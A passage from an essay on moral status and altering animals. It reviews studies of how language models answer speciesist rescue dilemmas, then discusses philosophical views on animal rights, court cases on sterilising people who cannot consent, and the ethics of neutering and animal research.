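AI models that rank beings by intelligence might one day rank a very capable AI above a human. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the six dilemmas from Study 1a to seven language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and each answered every question 50 times.

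When the human and the chimpanzee were equally capable, all seven models said every time that it was equally right to save either. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favoured it, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed neutral. When the human was more capable, every model except Llama 4 Maverick favoured the human. The same six also favoured the more intelligent of two humans, and did so more strongly than people did. In Study 1a, two-thirds of people said it was equally right to save either human.

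Although this evidence suggests that the models favour intelligence and not species, they strongly favoured humans when the researchers gave them the sinking-boat dilemmas from the earlier study of children. With a human in one boat and between one and a hundred dogs or pigs in the other, the models nearly always saved the human, even over a hundred animals. On a scale where 0 means no bias and about 15 means always choosing humans, the seven models scored between 13.4 and 15 against dogs. Adults had scored 9.9 and children 0.2.

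Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models do weigh intelligence, and save the human from the boat because they assume humans are more intelligent than dogs. That is possible, but intelligence would have to count for an enormous amount for one person to outweigh a hundred dogs. The researchers mention other possible reasons, such as the human's longer life.

The wording of the questions may explain more. The chimpanzee dilemmas describe mental capacities at length and hold suffering constant, so capacity is the obvious basis for an answer. The researchers admit that the models might have favoured some plainly irrelevant trait just as readily if the question had stressed it. They propose testing this by varying the traits highlighted, such as cuteness or legal status. Until someone runs that test, I don't think the chimpanzee result shows that these models have a general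 principle of favouring the intelligent.

Another problem is that developers train language models on huge amounts of published text, which probably includes these questionnaires and discussions of them. A model may therefore have learned which answer sounds ethical. This could also explain why all seven models scored as less speciesist than the average person on a standard attitude questionnaire.

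The models' other answers were less favourable to animals. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help write 1,003 speciesist remarks, such as praise for a pigskin jacket, and showed them to 17 models. On average the models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong. In another test, four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They objected 95% of the time when the animal was a cat, dog or dolphin, but went along with 59% of the sentences about pigs, cows and chickens. So models that had called humans and equally capable chimpanzees equal still followed ordinary Western customs about which animals are food.

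All seven models in the rescue test date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released far more capable ones. Some newer research looks at what models do instead of what they say, because tests based on written answers cannot show how a model will act when it has tools to use, as *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out.

*HarvestBench* (2026) had nine models decide whether a vehicle should run over animals in its path or avoid them at some cost, such as extra fuel. Across 7,201 decisions, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals and the much older GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. The models hit wild animals more often than farm animals, although farm animals usually fare worse. The researchers think the models were protecting a farmer's property more than showing compassion. Without the part of the instructions that mentioned moral behaviour, the models almost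 always ran the animals over.

These results depend so much on the instructions that it is misleading to speak of a model as having one settled view of what it values. A research summary in *StereoTales* (2026) reports that on other moral questions, too, models roughly match the average human answer, but their answers can change with the wording. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which tested models on a different subject, recommends describing such preferences as features of the text that models produce, without assuming that the models hold them.

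Changing a model can also change how much of a mind it attributes to animals. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), researchers altered models so that they would claim to be conscious, or disabled some effects of their safety training, and the altered models gave different answers about what animals are capable of. The researchers expect such differences to affect choices like the one between the human and the chimpanzee. If so, a developer could shift a model's moral choices without training it on a moral question.

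The five models that favour the chimpanzee were trained on overlapping collections of human writing, including work by philosophers who argue that intelligence matters and species does not. Their agreement is therefore not independent evidence of a flaw in human morality. Any value their answers may have for ethics lies in the reasons given, which people can assess for themselves.

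## Does a lower status remove rights against being altered?

Even if a dog counts for less than a person, the argument from lower status still needs its fourth premise, that humans may alter a being of lower status without its consent if this benefits others enough. Whether that premise is true depends on what the dog has less of.

### Weaker interests, weaker rights or no rights

A dog's lower status could mean that its interests count for less, as they do when Kagan multiplies them by a fraction. It could also mean that the dog's rights are weaker. A surgeon may not take a woman's kidney merely because a stranger would gain more than she would lose, and a dog might have similar protection that is easier to override. Or the dog may have no rights, in which case only the harm to its welfare counts against altering it.

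How much weight a being's interests get and whether it has rights are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A being could have a firm right not to be used for others even if its interests get half weight, or have no rights even if they get full weight.

McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, develops one version of the weaker-interests view. He thinks there are two reasons not to make a being suffer. The suffering is bad, and the being itself may matter. He suggests treating the second reason as a multiplier on the badness of the suffering, never less than 1. If a person's multiplier is 2, 90 units of her suffering count as 180, and relieving them takes priority over relieving 100 units in a simple creature that has no memories or desires. Kagan's fractions seem to imply that an animal's pain matters less than its badness warrants. McMahan's scale avoids this, though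 he notes that Kagan could avoid it too by setting the lowest multiplier at 1 and giving people a higher one.

McMahan is more confident that status affects the wrongness of killing than that it affects the wrongness of causing pain. He expects most people to agree that it is less wrong to kill a cow with ten contented years ahead of it than to kill a person, without her consent, who has only one week left and would be less contented. Yet he finds it hard to believe that a cow's physical pain matters less than the same pain in a person. Neutering causes a dog pain and also takes something from its future. An owner who shares McMahan's intuitions might give less weight to the dog's future loss because of its status, but would have to give full weight to the pain of surgery.

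Cohen (1986), in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, argues that animals have no rights, because a right is a claim that one party may exercise against another and animals cannot make such claims. He does not conclude that people may do whatever they like to animals, since a person can have duties to a being without rights. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson took a similar view of chickens. According to Kahane and Caviola in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, she thought that killing a chicken for dinner infringes no claim of the chicken's, and that a person may kill one chicken to save five.

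### Nozick's formula

The slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people" describes a view that denies animals rights without discounting their interests. As Nozick presents it in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the view holds that people should maximise the total happiness of all living beings and observe strict side constraints on what they do to humans. The first requirement, as he means it, only forbids sacrificing an animal unless others gain more than it loses. It does not require anyone to look for sacrifices that would produce a net gain.

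The formula appeals to people who think that humans have strict rights and stones have none, and who expect some beings to fall in between. It also resembles some existing law. Kahane and Caviola cite the observation that British rules on animal research require weighing the harm to the animals against the expected benefit, while nobody may justify harmful research on unwilling humans that way.

Nozick himself called the formula "too minimal". It forbids causing one person slight discomfort to save 10,000 animals from excruciating pain, and he wondered whether it would even allow penalties for cruelty. It would also let people sacrifice animals almost without limit if they always gained more from using animals than the animals lost. People would then be in the position of a monster that critics of utilitarianism imagine, which gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism requires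 everyone else to be sacrificed to it.

Nozick also doubted that an animal's experiences are all that matter. If they were, it would be hard to see what is wrong with killing animals painlessly and replacing them, or with breeding natural slaves who were content. He concluded that utilitarianism "won't do as the whole story" even for animals, but he did not say what should replace it.

Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, finds part of an answer in Nozick's other writings. Nozick based people's rights on their ability to guide their lives by an overall conception of how to live, which he thought made a meaningful life possible. Milburn suggests that a cow's affection for her calf may give her life some meaning too. If so, Nozick's reasoning could support limited rights for cows, though a critic could reply that a cow still has no overall conception of how to live.

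Medical research is a good test of the formula, because a few animals may suffer badly for the sake of a great many people. Wendler (2021), in *A Test of ‘Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People’*, asks whether the trade-offs in welfare that the formula permits in this research are acceptable. Wendler concludes that the formula is mistaken because at least some side constraints protect sentient animals.

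In an invented case, an experiment causes a dog 1,000 units of agony and leads to a cream that spares 2,000 people 1 unit of itching each. A formula that compares the suffering caused with the suffering prevented permits the experiment. A utilitarian may object that real agony is far worse than 1,000 itches, but that only raises the number of people the cream must help before the experiment becomes acceptable. Anyone who thinks no number of itches could justify the experiment believes the dog has some protection beyond the weight given to its pain.

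Wendler's conclusion is a problem for people who believe in a hierarchy of moral status, because the formula was one of their more plausible options. It let them rank people above animals without having to explain why a dog's pain should count for less than an equal pain in a person.

### Equal rights

Tom Regan thought animals have the same basic right as people. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he attributes equal inherent value to every "subject-of-a-life", a being with experiences and a welfare that matter to it. This value doesn't depend on the being's usefulness to others, and nobody may treat it as a resource. Kant's position is similar, but he gave this protection only to moral agents. For Regan, no total benefit to other people can justify deliberately harming even one subject-of-a-life. He writes in *The Philosophy of Animal Rights* (reprinted in 2025) that nobody has a right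 to benefit from violating another's rights, whether the victim is human or not.

This does not rule out all harm. Abbate explains in *Animal Rights and the Duty to Harm* that Regan's duty to treat others with respect is absolute, while his duty not to harm them can be overridden. A vet may hurt a dog to cure it, for example. In Regan's best-known exception, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan would throw out the dog, because he thinks it loses less by dying than a person would. The dog would have drowned anyway if no one had gone overboard, but a laboratory animal would have been safe if the researchers had left it alone. The same is true of a healthy dog whose owner wants it neutered for his own convenience.

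Abbate thinks a rights theorist must allow more than this. In one example, Mary, who has a severe cognitive disability, is about to pour away a medicine that could save a hundred people, and Sam can stop her only by tackling her. Sam surely may do so, even though Mary is in no danger. Abbate also defends a company that tested an ingredient of its plant-based burger on 188 rats, arguing that the burger could spare huge numbers of animals from factory farms. Here Abbate departs from Regan, who rejected all harmful research on animals, but agrees with him that nobody may kill one individual to prevent a billion headaches.

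The example of Mary is persuasive, but it gives little support to altering animals for convenience. Sam inflicts a small harm to prevent a disaster, and he could do the same to any human. Mary's disability prevents him from reasoning with her, but it does not lower her status.

Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion from Kant's own theory. Korsgaard, in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, starts with what people commit themselves to when they pursue something because it is good for them:

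1. When someone chooses to pursue her own good, she treats it as something that others have reason to respect.
2. She makes this claim simply because she is a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
3. Animals are also creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
4. So she cannot consistently make the claim for herself and deny it to animals.

Kant thought that only rational beings were ends in themselves, because only they can make moral laws for one another. Korsgaard agrees that animals cannot do this, but thinks Kant overlooked a step in his argument and that animals are ends in themselves too. If she is right, nobody may sacrifice an animal's good to promote someone else's. She adds that even if pain mattered less to animals than to humans, it would still be wrong for people to inflict it on them for human benefit. On her account, then, having weaker interests would not weaken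 an animal's right against such treatment.

Korsgaard also objects to adding pains across individuals, as Nozick's formula does. She thinks pain is bad because it is bad for the creature that feels it. If two people are each in pain, there is no third being for whom the two pains together are worse, so it is unclear why anyone should add them up and weigh the total against a dog's agony. This explains why the itches in the invented case might never justify the experiment. But it also makes it harder to explain why a rescuer should save five people instead of one, which Korsgaard admits is a difficult issue.

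Korsgaard calls it "simply inconsistent" to protect humans in Kant's way while weighing harms to animals against benefits. That seems too strong. Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, argues that Kantians can owe duties directly to animals and still weigh consequences in deciding how to treat them, because animal welfare lacks the special dignity that Kant saw in a rational will. This is consistent if rationality is what protects people from being sacrificed. But defenders of that view must explain what protects babies and people with radical cognitive disabilities.

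### Restricted or graded rights?

Kagan calls the view that people have rights and animals do not "restricted deontology". Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they would do more good. Kagan sees why the restricted version is attractive. As Kahane and Caviola quote him, he expects most people to refuse to kill one person to save five, but to accept killing one rabbit to save five rabbits. Because all six rabbits have the same status, any reluctance to kill the one must come from something like a right. Surveys suggest that people are more reluctant than Kagan expected.

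Kagan nevertheless rejects the restricted version. According to Elmore, Kagan thinks animals have at least some of whatever capacity gives people rights. If that capacity is autonomy, a dog that decides whether to chase its tail or a squirrel has a little of it, so it should have a weak right. Someone could reply that rights depend on a more demanding ability, such as Nozick's ability to guide a whole life, which dogs may lack completely. But many humans lack that ability too, so this reply would leave them unprotected.

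Graded rights can take more than one form. Kahane and Caviola describe a version on which people may sacrifice a pig for humans but may not sacrifice one pig for five other pigs. On another version, closer to Kagan's, the lower a being's status, the weaker its protection, so it takes less to justify sacrificing one pig for other pigs than sacrificing one person for other people. Kagan is not a deontologist himself, but he recommends graded rights to those who are.

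Woollard (2021), in *‘Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people’*, argues that people's bodies belong to them, so others normally need their consent before making substantial changes to their bodies. People act on the world through their bodies, the world acts on them through their bodies, and much of what is good or bad for them happens to their bodies. Woollard thinks this is also true of a cow, but that the cow's claim to her body is weaker because she has a simpler kind of agency and no view of her own moral standing for other people to undermine. Woollard would therefore allow scientists to infect a few giraffes to make a vaccine for a large population of giraffes, but not to infect people without their consent.

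Woollard says that when an animal cannot decide what should happen to its body, the body still belongs to it if others decide according to its interests and desires. An owner who has his dog neutered to protect its health can meet this condition. If he does it to keep urine off the carpet, he is treating the dog's body as his own, and he needs a benefit large enough to override the dog's claim to its body.

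### How large a benefit would be enough?

On a graded view, a right has a threshold, the amount of good that must be at stake before someone may override it. Kagan's practical realism gives a reason for such thresholds. It favours simple rules because people often misjudge particular cases. People make fewer mistakes when far more good than harm is at stake, so a rule against harming the innocent can allow exceptions in those cases.

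Suppose an intervention harms an animal by 5 units and benefits others by 40, or 8 times the harm. A plain utilitarian would allow it because the benefit is greater than the harm. But if the animal has a right that can be overridden only when the benefit is at least 10 times the harm, the intervention is wrong unless others gain at least 50. A person's right might be overridden only at 1,000 times the harm, so doing the same thing to her would be wrong unless others gained at least 5,000. These thresholds are invented, and Kagan does not say what the real ones would be.

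| View | Others gain 1 | Others gain 40 | Others gain 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's formula: full weight, no rights | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weaker interests: weight of 0.4, no rights | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed |
| Graded right that yields at 10 times the cost | Wrong | Wrong | Allowed |
| Regan's or Korsgaard's equal rights | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Combining weaker interests with a weaker right changes the result. At a weight of 0.4, the animal's loss of 5 counts as only 2. A benefit of 40 is then 20 times the loss, which permits an intervention that the right would otherwise forbid. This again risks double counting, because the animal's low status already explains why its right yields at 10 rather than 1,000.

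It also matters how the 60 units are distributed. They might all go to one person whose life the intervention saves, or be spread over 6,000 people who each gain a hundredth of a unit. A believer in graded rights has to decide whether tiny gains can add up to override a right. If they can, a fashion that slightly pleases enough people could justify almost any surgery on a dog. It would be more sensible to count only benefits that are reasonably serious for at least one individual, which would also deal with the case of the billion headaches.

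### Trivial benefits

Most people who alter pets and farm animals gain less from it than a life-saving vaccine. Nozick imagines a man who enjoys swinging a baseball bat, but the only place he can swing it is where a cow is standing, and the swing would smash her skull. The man could touch his toes instead, though he would enjoy that less. Nozick asks what principle could forbid the swing and still allow people to kill animals for the extra pleasure of eating them. He admits that a stubborn reader could avoid the problem by approving of the swing. Few readers will want to do that, and it is at least as hard to find a principle that forbids the swing but lets an owner crop a dog's ears because he likes the look.

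Cropping a dog's ears for looks is unjustified even if the dog has no rights, as long as its pain and lasting loss outweigh the owner's pleasure. Discounting the dog's interests would change this only if they counted for very little. If the dog loses 10 units of well-being and the owner gains 0.5, the dog's interests would have to count for less than a twentieth of the owner's, and even Kagan thinks that people tend to rank animals too low. Sencerz, in *Toward a Moderate Hierarchical View About the Moral Status of Animals*, would consider how significant the affected interests are as well as how developed the animal's mind is, and the look of a dog's ears hardly seems a significant interest of its owner's.

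A trivial benefit can still justify an even more trivial harm, such as a moment's discomfort while an owner clips a dog's fur into a shape he likes. Without side constraints, a mere preference can also decide between equal harms. Woollard points out that someone would then be permitted to kill one cow to save another merely because he preferred the colour of the second cow's coat, since one cow dies either way. She thinks this plainly wrongs the cow he kills, which is a good reason to give cows at least a weak right.

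The views differ more when the benefits are larger. Suppose that neutering does a dog 10 units of harm and saves its owner 15 units of trouble over the years. Nozick's formula allows the operation, but a graded right that gives way only when the benefit is at least 10 times the harm forbids it. If the same operation on a stray prevented 200 units of suffering among unwanted puppies, the graded right would allow it, but Korsgaard would still object to sacrificing the stray's good for the sake of others. She and Regan leave room for neutering that benefits the dog itself, which the argument from incapacity tries to justify.

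## When may a being that cannot consent be altered?

A woman who understands sterilisation can choose it for any reason. Someone deciding for a woman who cannot understand it must show that the operation is good for her, and often needs a judge's agreement. Among humans, then, being unable to consent brings extra protection. An owner who says that his dog cannot decide for itself is using the same fact to claim more freedom. Whether he is entitled to that freedom depends on what guardians of humans may do, and on whether he could meet the same conditions.

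### How to decide for someone else

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards. Under the best interests standard, a guardian chooses what would generally be good for the patient. Under substituted judgement, the guardian chooses what the patient would have chosen if able. Suppose an unconscious Jehovah's Witness will die without a blood transfusion. A guardian using substituted judgement would refuse the transfusion because the patient would have refused it, while a guardian who considered only her health would accept it.

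Substituted judgement works best for people who once had views of their own, but some American courts have used it for people who never could make the decision. A New Jersey court did so in the case of a woman with Down's syndrome whose parents wanted her sterilised. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A competent woman has a right to have children and a right to be sterilised, and may choose between them.
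2. A woman should not lose that choice because she is unable to make it.
3. So a court should make it for her, by asking what she would decide if she were competent but took her own incapacity into account.

It is unclear what that question means. If she has never formed a view about having children, the judge can rely on little except what seems sensible to him. Guardians also don't always follow a patient's wishes, even when they think they know them. *What Would Miffy Do?* (Janssens 2024) cites a study of elderly patients in which almost a third of the proxies who believed the patient would refuse consented anyway.

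A United Nations committee on disability rights wants to replace the best interests standard with "the best interpretation of will and preferences", but Skowron (2019) notes in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* that the committee has given little guidance on what this means.

In 1980, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future. He thought that children hold some adult rights "in trust", so adults can violate these rights before the child is old enough to use them. For example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate its later right to walk down the street. The bioethicist Dena Davis gives the example of sterilising a child. Feinberg thought that irreversible decisions should wait until the child can make them. *The child's right to an open future* (Darby, 2013) applies the principle to circumcising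 boys for non-medical reasons.

In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum doubts that the right can settle such questions. Parents could hardly raise a child if they had to keep every option open, since practising the violin takes time away from gymnastics. If they need to keep only the important options open, something other than the right has to explain which options are important. Feinberg's example is also misleading, because it would be wrong to cut off a baby's legs even if the baby were never going to walk. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that any good argument made in the name of this right rests on the child's interests or on other rights.

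Both sides of the dispute over puberty blockers, drugs that some doctors give to children distressed about their sex, appeal to the child's open future. Jorgensen, Athéa and Masson (2024), in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*, use it to argue for delaying medical transition until adulthood. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* (2025) uses it to support giving young people more say. Both can do so because puberty itself makes lasting changes, so waiting also closes some options.

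Feinberg's idea is still a useful reminder to wait when a child will later be able to decide and waiting would do little harm. It does not protect those who will never be able to decide. A dog has no future autonomy to protect, so any protection it has must come from its present interests and rights, as with the baby in Millum's example who would never walk.

### Carrie Buck and Eve

In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing the heads of certain state institutions to sterilise inmates with supposedly hereditary mental disabilities, if this was in "the best interests of the patients and of society". One institution chose Carrie Buck, who was 18. The law gave her notice, a guardian, a hearing she could attend and several chances to appeal. Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, wrote for the United States Supreme Court that this procedure protected her rights with great care. He argued that since a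 country may ask its best citizens to die for it, it may ask for a smaller sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State". He also wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough" and compared the operation to compulsory vaccination.

This is very close to the argument from lower status, though the law referred to the patient's best interests. By adding society's interests to hers, it let officials count savings to taxpayers as a reason to operate on her. Holmes's comparison with vaccination is poor because the earlier case he cited concerned a law that applied to adults generally, protected the people it vaccinated, and punished refusal with a five-dollar fine.

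The procedure looked careful, but it did not protect Buck because everyone involved was asking the wrong question. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that her own lawyer was also close to the law's supporters and barely defended her. American states sterilised almost 70,000 people, according to Teaching American History. Later rulings have all but overturned the decision, as Encyclopedia.com's *Buck v. Bell* explains, but the Supreme Court has never expressly overturned it.

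The Supreme Court of Canada took the opposite approach in *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), usually called *Re Eve*. Eve was 24 and had a learning disability. She had so much trouble communicating that even a psychiatrist could not be sure what she understood. She had grown close to a fellow student, and they had talked of marriage. Her mother, a widow approaching sixty, feared that Eve would become pregnant and that she herself would have to bring up the baby, so she asked for permission to have Eve sterilised.

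Justice La Forest, writing for the court, sympathised with the mother but gave her burden no weight, because judges may use this power only to protect the person who cannot decide. He then considered what Eve herself would gain. Nobody had shown that giving birth would be more stressful for her than for other women, and studies had found that parents with mental disabilities were as fond of their children as other parents. A lower court had approved removing her womb, which would also have ended her periods, but a woman who needs a lot of help with periods will probably still need help using the toilet. La Forest weighed these doubtful benefits against an irreversible loss, major surgery, and evidence that people with mental disabilities often felt degraded by being sterilised.

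He concluded that no court should authorise sterilisation without consent unless the person's physical or mental health requires it. Even then, those who want the operation must prove that it is needed, and the person must have an independent representative. A later judge can change a wrong decision about where a child should live but cannot undo a sterilisation.

English judges thought a complete ban went too far. In 1987 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the sterilisation of a 17-year-old girl. In 2013 King allowed DE, the man with the long-standing girlfriend, to have a vasectomy although his health did not require one. The couple had already had a baby, and he had consistently said he did not want another. Carers had since watched them so closely that the relationship nearly ended, and a vasectomy would let them be alone together again.

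That seems the right decision for DE, and a Canadian court following *Re Eve* could not have made it. But judging case by case leaves more room for relatives to present their own interests as the patient's. In 1969 a Kentucky court let surgeons take a kidney from a man with a severe learning disability to save his brother, because it judged that losing his brother would hurt him more than losing the kidney. That may have been true, but a family could use the same reasoning to take almost anything from him. In DE's case, the benefit was plainly his, and the decision matched what he had said he wanted.

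### Ashley and intersex infants

In 2004 doctors in Seattle began giving a six-year-old girl known as Ashley high doses of oestrogen to stop her growing. They also removed her womb and breast buds. Ashley had a severe brain impairment and could not walk, talk or sit up, and nobody expected this to change. Her parents wanted to keep her small enough to lift, bathe and take on outings, and to spare her periods and the discomfort of large breasts when she was strapped into a chair.

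Ashley's parents could say that she would benefit because a child who is easy to carry gets moved more often and spends more time with her family. Many disability campaigners replied that the doctors had changed a child's body to make up for a lack of equipment and paid help. The case for limiting her growth was stronger than that for removing her womb, which faces La Forest's objection about periods. But the growth treatment was necessary only if a hoist and more carers could not have given her the same benefit. The hospital's ethics committee approved the plan without going to court, and the hospital later admitted that it should have obtained a court order before removing her womb. Waiting would not have let Ashley decide for herself, and the growth treatment works only while a child is growing.

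Intersex infants, whose sex characteristics do not fit the usual male or female pattern, are in a different position, because most of them will grow up able to decide. Surgeons have often operated on these infants to make their genitals look more typical, hoping to spare them stigma and reassure their parents. The surgery can reduce sexual sensation or fertility, and it may give the child a body that does not match the sex the child later identifies with. Some operations are urgent, such as those that allow urine to drain, but a change of appearance can usually wait. In 2015 Malta banned such treatment when it can be put off until the child is able to consent. A surgeon might reply that an older child will remember the operation and may already have been teased. These are real drawbacks of waiting, but they seem less serious than a permanent mistake.

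Taken together, the cases suggest five tests for altering someone who cannot consent:

- **Benefit:** it must be good for that individual, whatever it does for others.
- **Necessity:** no gentler method would achieve the same thing.
- **Reversibility:** the harder it is to undo, the stronger the evidence must be.
- **Independent review:** someone with nothing to gain should check the decision.
- **Waiting:** if the individual may later be able to decide, and delay does little harm, the guardian should wait.

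### Research on people and on animals

Medical research is harder to justify by these tests because it mainly benefits other people. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on humans, still allows some research on people who cannot consent, but a representative must agree. If the participant is unlikely to benefit, the study must aim to help the group she belongs to, be impossible to do with people who can consent, and involve only minimal risk and burden. American rules define minimal risk as roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. If the participant can assent, researchers must ask her, and they should respect her dissent.

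Dissent is not always decisive. Johnson (2023) explains in *A New Strategy for Animal Research* that parents may overrule a child who objects to joining a study if it offers a treatment the child needs and cannot get elsewhere.

Rules for animal research mostly follow the "three Rs": replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine the methods so that they hurt less. *Ethical and Scientific Pitfalls Concerning Laboratory Research with Non-Human Primates* quotes a European directive under which procedures that cause severe and lasting pain that nobody can relieve "should be prohibited". It also points out that some institutions wrote rules for both human and animal research, but omitted the principle of not using a subject merely as a means from the animal rules.

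A researcher may therefore take a little blood from a two-year-old if her parents agree, but may give a monkey a fatal disease if the expected benefit is large enough. Neither can consent, so inability to consent cannot explain the difference. Anyone who defends treating them differently must say that the monkey has a lower moral status or weaker rights.

Arnason, in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, offers a reason not to apply the consent rule to animals. If the rule exists to respect autonomy, it does not cover beings that have none. This is a good answer to the claim that research without consent is always wrong, but it does not justify the present rules, because the same reasoning would leave babies unprotected too.

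Some writers would extend the human protections to at least a few species. In *Chimpanzees as vulnerable subjects in research*, Johnson and Barnard (2014) argue that third parties should decide on each chimpanzee's behalf, and that researchers should obtain its assent and not choose chimpanzees merely because they are convenient. *Should biomedical research with great apes be restricted?* reviewed 60 articles on great apes and found 25 in favor of a total ban, 13 in favor of protections like those for vulnerable humans, 8 in favor of weaker restrictions and 14 in favor of none.

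### Can an animal refuse?

Kantin and Wendler (2015), in *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?*, give two reasons to pay attention when an animal resists. One is that the procedure is probably distressing it, which matters for every animal used in research. The other is that some beings have a stake in directing their own lives, which Kantin and Wendler think is true of chimpanzees at least. With such beings, researchers should respect dissent even if the animal isn't distressed, and seek assent when they can.

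Johnson thinks mice and zebrafish can dissent too, because dissent does not require understanding what an experiment is for. People can misread a struggle or a cry, though. The animal may only be tired or hungry, or dislike that researcher. A prey animal may freeze when frightened, so a rabbit that keeps still on the table is not necessarily willing. Recognising dissent therefore takes someone who knows the species and the individual.

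A researcher who recognises an animal's dissent can override it, train the animal not to resist, or change the experiment. Training often makes a procedure less frightening. But as Janssens points out, the trust it creates also makes an animal easier to exploit, and a monkey that has learned to hold still may no longer show when it objects. Johnson prefers changing the experiment, partly because fear distorts results. Stress dulls pain responses in rodents, for example. Some researchers already let animals leave. A team at Emory University left pet dogs unrestrained during brain scans so that they could walk out of the scanner.

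Janssens objects that an animal's behaviour is a poor substitute for a decision because the animal cannot foresee what will follow. A chimpanzee might fight an anaesthetic that would spare it pain. It might also happily play a game for treats, not knowing that the researchers will kill it afterwards to examine its brain. Janssens would rather have a well-informed human decide for the animal, ideally someone who knows it personally but has nothing to gain, with help from an expert on the species.

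Pepper and Healey can accept most of this, because they let an animal's choice settle a question only when the animal understands the question. They describe Hubert, a stray cat who sometimes prefers sitting in the snow to coming indoors. Hubert knows what it is like to be in either place, so Dan, who feeds him, must leave him outside even though he might get frostbite or be hit by a car. But if a deadly virus is spreading among the local cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated, because Hubert cannot understand viruses.

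Even then, Hubert's resistance is one reason against the vaccination. In another of their examples, a cat called Sorensen is terrified of the vet and needs an operation for a minor complaint. His owner may do better to leave him with some stiffness than to put him through the operation.

Janssens's objection is much stronger against assent than against dissent. A chimpanzee that cooperates has not agreed to die, whereas a cat struggling in terror is suffering, whether or not it has decided anything. An owner may have a good enough reason to go ahead, but he has to weigh that reason against the suffering.

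### Vets, neutering and cosmetic surgery

A dog will never be able to decide about surgery, so waiting can only mean waiting until it is clear that the dog needs the operation. The other four tests apply to pets much as they do to people. On the benefit and necessity tests, common practices come out roughly like this:

| Practice | Who mainly benefits | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a broken leg | The animal | Care |
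| Vaccinating against a serious disease | The animal, and often others | Care |
| Neutering to treat or prevent a likely illness | The animal | Care, if the evidence fits its sex, breed and age |
| Neutering a tomcat so that he can roam safely | The cat and the owner | Care, if nothing gentler would work |
| Neutering to stop urine marking indoors | The owner | Lower status |
| Cropping ears or docking a tail for looks | The owner | Lower status |
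| Removing claws to protect furniture | The owner | Lower status |

Most veterinary treatment is easy to justify, even when the animal struggles. But not everything called treatment is done for the animal's sake. Janssens notes that owners sometimes keep a dying animal alive too long because they cannot bear to lose it.

Neutering is harder to judge because the medical case for it varies so much. Spaying prevents womb infections, which can kill an older female, and castration prevents testicular cancer, but researchers at the University of California, Davis, have linked early neutering in golden retrievers to joint disease. The evidence therefore doesn't support recommending that every dog be neutered at six months for its health, though a vet who recommends it for a particular dog may well be right.

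The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends neutering a cat by imagining what the cat would want. As Janssens reports, Nussbaum grants that the cat might enjoy having kittens, but thinks repeated pregnancies would exhaust her. Nussbaum adds that a protective mother who knew her kittens might end up in a shelter would probably choose not to have them. Janssens wonders whether a male cat would agree, and points out that nobody knows what the urge to mate feels like to a cat.

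A bigger problem with the argument about the kittens is that Nussbaum asks what a cat with human knowledge would choose, much as the New Jersey court asked what a woman would choose if she were competent. Sparing the mother exhaustion benefits her, but sparing kittens a life in a shelter mainly benefits others. That is a good reason to prevent litters, but a guardian who followed *Re Eve* could not use it.

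The best argument for neutering an animal in its own interests resembles the argument in DE's case. An unneutered tomcat that goes outdoors fights, catches diseases from bites and wanders across roads, and his owner may have to shut him in to keep him safe. Neutering can give him more freedom, just as the vasectomy did for DE. The argument is weaker for a male dog with a secure garden and an owner who walks him on a lead. If the owner still thinks the dog would be calmer and happier without his sex hormones, a vet can fit an implant that suppresses them for six months or a year. The owner can then see how the dog fares before doing anything permanent.

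Neutering strays to prevent large numbers of starving kittens fails the benefit test if the strays gain little from it, but defending it may not require claiming that cats have lower status. Defenders can point out that a cat cannot use contraception and has less to lose than a woman. They would still have to explain why they may impose even that smaller loss for the sake of others. Few people would allow a woman to be sterilized without her consent for that reason, even if she happened not to want children and so had less to lose.

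Owners sometimes defend declawing, which removes the last bone of each toe, by saying they would otherwise give the cat away. The operation may save the cat from a shelter, but only because the owner has threatened to send it there. No judge should accept a similar argument from a mother who said she would abandon her daughter unless doctors sterilised her. A shelter that cannot find another home for a cat has a better case for declawing, though it should first suggest scratching posts and regular claw trimming.

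Almost no decision to alter an animal gets an independent review, since even the vet is paid for the operation. Requiring court approval for every operation on a cat would be absurd, but a vet can ask what the animal will gain and refuse to operate if it will gain nothing.

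## May animals be redesigned to suit farming?

A vet asked to declaw a cat can examine the cat and consider what it will gain, but a breeder planning next year's hens cannot examine them because they do not exist yet. Philosophers use the word "disenhancement" for altering an animal so that it loses a capacity, usually to reduce its suffering in poor conditions. The example they discuss most is a hen bred to be blind.

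### Blind hens

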